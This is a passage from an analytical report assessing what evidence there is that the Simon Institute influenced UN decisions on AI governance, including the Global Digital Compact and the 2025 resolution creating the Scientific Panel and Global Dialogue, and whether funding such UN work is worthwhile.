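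Researchers seem to take the institute seriously. Stauffer is one of about 30 authors of Velasco, Martinet and colleagues' *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, along with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zeng Yi, who sat on the UN's Advisory Body. Three of the others, Julia Morse, Robert Trager and Ranjit Lall, wrote *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) while governments were negotiating the panel. They thank Kevin Kohler for feedback. Kohler may have worked for the institute, but the paper doesn't give his affiliation. Even if he did, the thanks would show that researchers valued his comments, not that diplomats did.

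There seems to be no record of a negotiator saying that a workshop changed a delegation's position, or of a government repeating one of the institute's proposals in a statement. Either would be better evidence of use. UN resolutions are unlikely to credit the institute because they normally cite only other UN documents, but the UN AI Advisory Body's final report lists the body's donors and 2024 meetings. The institute is on neither list, although it could have attended a meeting that someone else hosted.

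### The 2023 recommendations and the adopted texts

Two of the institute's four recommendations from 2023 have some counterpart in the Global Digital Compact, and the other two have none. The four did not include the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, which were the compact's main decisions on AI.

| 2023 recommendation | Global Digital Compact (2024) | Resolution A/RES/79/325 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
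| More AI expertise at the UN and in poorer countries | Partnerships for AI training, but no scholarships to leading AI centres or UN forecasters | Discussion of capacity gaps, and donors' travel support for participants from developing countries |
| International forum for AI auditors | Absent | Absent |
| Public sharing of AI incidents | Absent | Absent, apart from a general aim to share "lessons learned" |
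| Compatible safety standards | A call for standards bodies to cooperate on compatible AI standards | Discussion of how to make governance approaches compatible |

The institute's proposals match the UN's decisions most closely on standards, but many others wanted standards too. The UN AI Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by June 2024, up from 3 in 2018, and proposed an exchange to sort out their conflicting definitions. Training was just as popular, and the General Assembly passed a separate resolution on building countries' AI capacity in July 2024, before it adopted the compact.

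The Advisory Body also recommended that governments voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents through the new dialogue, but governments left this out of both texts. The omission illustrates how hard this kind of influence is, since a small think tank had little chance of getting in an idea that the Secretary-General's own experts could not.

Other groups proposed ideas that overlapped with the institute's. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, consulted 41 people from 25 organisations for its submission to the compact. The submission's principles included accountability and transparency. The institute had also asked for accountability, and the compact includes a commitment to promote it. The wording alone can't show whether either group influenced that commitment.

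The institute had less success with its response to the first full draft in 2024. According to *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, the institute wanted governments to agree on red lines and to treat advanced AI separately from narrow systems, but the compact's section on AI does neither. These requests were the most specific to the institute's concern with frontier AI, so their absence is stronger evidence about its influence than the matches on training and standards.

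However, comparing texts misses cases where advisers kept a bad clause out of the final version, which is sometimes their best work. The institute could have influenced the compact in this way, but someone in the negotiations would have to confirm it.

### The 2025 design of the panel and dialogue

The institute's 2025 report on the design of the two bodies does not seem to be public, so its proposals can't be compared with the resolution line by line. The resolution can still be compared with the institute's broader aims of a fast panel, an evidence-based dialogue, and support from both the US and China.

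During the negotiations, the text seems to have moved away from the institute's position on speed. Morse and colleagues quote the zero draft of 19 March 2025, in which the panel would assess AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" through "timely and adaptive outputs". In the final text, the UN General Assembly dropped "capabilities" and called for one annual summary report, with thematic briefs if the panel considers them necessary. The panel's co-chairs can also update the Assembly up to twice a year. That leaves some room for quick warnings, but less than the Advisory Body wanted when it proposed special reports on emerging risks.

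The resolution requires the panel to present its annual report at the dialogue, which gives the dialogue regular evidence. This fits the institute's second aim. But this provision was in the zero draft, and the Advisory Body had proposed something similar in 2024, so it can't be traced to the institute.

The panel's structure changed a good deal over the same months. The zero draft proposed a committee of 40 advisers elected by the General Assembly and another of 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General. Morse and the other Oxford researchers had published a detailed design whose central proposal was to replace the advisers with a council of 40 member states, which could amend the panel's report by a two-thirds vote. Governments instead chose a single panel of 40 individuals and left it to set up its own working groups.

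Bargaining between governments would explain much of the result even if think tanks had no influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The adopted procedure looks like a compromise, because the Secretary-General only has to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations, but the Assembly makes the appointments.

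Accounts from outside the institute usually credit the Advisory Body. In The Global Observatory, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, the body's former research lead, traces the panel from the body's recommendations through the compact to the talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. She does not mention the institute, but she had little reason to name every adviser in a short article, so the omission is only slight evidence against the institute's influence.

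Anyone with the institute's proposals could better test its influence by comparing them with successive drafts. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists written submissions from 1 to 21 February 2025, a zero draft on 19 March, and four revisions between 15 May and 17 July. A distinctive proposal that appeared in a paper by the institute and then in the next draft would be much stronger evidence than a resemblance to the final text. It would still be necessary to check whether other submissions made the same proposal, such as the one that the digital rights group Access Now (2025) sent on 20 February.

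### Timing, money and shared credit

Open Philanthropy's grant came too late to have prompted the idea of the panel. By April 2024 the Advisory Body had published its interim report and closed the online consultation on it. The institute had made its submission to the compact a year earlier.

The UN AI Advisory Body continued to consult experts after March, however. Of the 19 expert sessions it lists on particular topics, 12 took place in May 2024. It also had more than 340 experts surveyed about AI's risks that month, and over 120 about its opportunities in August. Given these dates, staff paid from the grant could have contributed to any of this, but there is no sign that they did.

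Jaan Tallinn, who funds the institute through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was one of the body's 39 members. The body therefore included someone who worried about advanced AI, whether or not the institute gave it any advice. His membership doesn't show that he raised the institute's ideas there.

The grant probably mattered more to the 2025 work on the panel's design, all of which fell within the grant's two years. But Tallinn's money would have kept some of the institute going without it, so the grant's contribution is the work that a smaller institute would have dropped. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of which workshops or papers that includes.

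Some of that work might also have gone ahead elsewhere. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a meeting in New York on 5 February 2026, where ambassadors, UN officials and experts discussed how to make the panel and the dialogue effective. The foundation has long-standing UN ties and can gather such people without the Simon Institute. The institute may have offered more technical depth or better contacts in Geneva, but a funder would need to check this.

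The critic who commented on the institute's 2022 review, whom the institute called Nuño in its reply, described this problem as uncertainty about the institute's "Shapley and counterfactual value". Suppose two groups brief the same diplomat, and either briefing would have been enough to change her mind. The counterfactual impact of each group is zero, because the other would have succeeded alone. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages what each group adds over every order in which they could have joined, which here gives each group half the credit. An organisation that mostly works with partners can therefore deserve credit and still make little difference to the outcome.

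### What the institute and its funders thought it was worth

The Simon Institute has tried to estimate what would have happened without it, but only for its early work. In its 2022 review, it called these estimates "at best, educated guesses". The only estimate in dollars is for the 2021 biosecurity dinner, which a grantmaker valued at about $50,000, seven or eight times what it cost.

Estimating policy impact from that funder's valuation would require knowing what the delegates at the dinner did differently afterwards and whether those changes made a pandemic less likely. The institute wrote that without its help the visiting researchers would have been "less likely" to see how diplomacy works behind the scenes. The commenter asked how much less likely, but didn't get a number.

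The commenter had similar doubts about the institute's workshop with the Cambridge centre. They questioned whether it would have happened anyway, and thought it "extremely non-committal" that UN bodies afterwards "stated an interest" in catastrophic risk. UNDRR and the International Science Council published a report with the institute the following year, which at least partly answers the second doubt.

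The institute, which had secured about two years of funding by then, thanked the commenter but said a full answer was not the best use of its time. It added that its blog was written for a UN audience, so the commenter might "understandably remain on the fence". The commenter later apologized for the criticism's tone and "inhuman" bar, saying it had not been exactly wrong but should have been private. The question about counterfactual impact remained unanswered.

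A more recent outside opinion is about as uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recommended the institute to donors with "low" confidence. He explained that even a low rating was high praise, because most organisations would not make the list at all, and that low ratings often reflected his lack of time to investigate. He was also unsure about the institute because, he wrote, useful work and mere talk in diplomacy often look the same for a long time, and its focus on the UN made it even harder to judge. He thought it could make good use of more than $2 million.

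Other entries in the same list give examples of firmer evidence. For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Mowshowitz cites endorsements from a former adviser to the prime minister and a senior policy adviser, and he had checked with a contact who knew the UK government. He still gave it low confidence, partly because he found its requests too moderate. The AI Standards Lab, which helps to write safety standards, had got some of its text into official documents and received a high rating. Such proof is easier to get from a standards committee than from private diplomacy, but endorsements from a few named diplomats would greatly strengthen the institute's case.

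The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants in 2024 and 2025 suggest that its evaluators still saw promise in the institute. The grants are not fully independent of Mowshowitz's view, because he was one of the fund's evaluators in both years. They also reflect forecasts of what more money could achieve, and the fund's announcements contain no evidence of past influence on the UN.

### Is UN work on AI worth funding?

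Influencing the UN would achieve little if its decisions on AI didn't matter. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that they may not. It says that institutions that work by consensus are too slow for a technology that changes this quickly, that the UN can't enforce its decisions, and that its resolutions will be "effectively impotent" if the US or China refuses to take part. The article also expresses doubt that a single process can produce the best research on safe AI while trying to spread AI's benefits fairly.

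The divide between the US and China gives this argument some force. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised international control of AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The commenter on the institute's 2022 review had suggested that restraint by the US, China and perhaps the UK might be enough to avoid the worst outcomes. If so, funding work with the other 190 or so UN members would improve safety much less than funding talks between those few.

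Supporters of the UN route start with the countries that other efforts leave out. The UN AI Advisory Body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, and only seven countries had joined all of them. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2025), Vidisha Mishra and Nicole Manger stress that governments adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote at a time when consensus was rare. Neither the US nor China blocked it, but a non-binding resolution is easier to let pass, so this is little evidence of what either would accept later.

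There is also an argument for building weak institutions early. The Advisory Body found that governments had little interest in an expensive new agency, and thought nobody had yet made the case for one with enforcement powers. But it warned that AI develops so fast that a response to a visible threat may come too late. Regular assessments and a standing forum would give governments something to strengthen if, for example, developers came close to building systems that nobody could control. On this view, the panel and the dialogue are worth having even if they achieve little for years. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that governments would agree to strengthen them in time.

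Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, but it produced only non-binding areas of agreement. A co-lead of its session on safe AI argued in Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that a good result would be a shared commitment to scientific consensus, which would connect separate reports on AI safety from the UK, Singapore and the Global South. Even an organisation as small as the Simon Institute could plausibly help with this modest goal.

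The panel still has to earn the trust this would require. A week after the panel released its preliminary report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report had not shown how it secures its independence. Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of UN involvement.

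According to Mowshowitz, by late 2025 the institute was shifting its focus from the Global South towards China, which he considered more important. Success there would depend more on private talks than on the wording of UN resolutions, so outsiders would find the institute's influence even harder to see.
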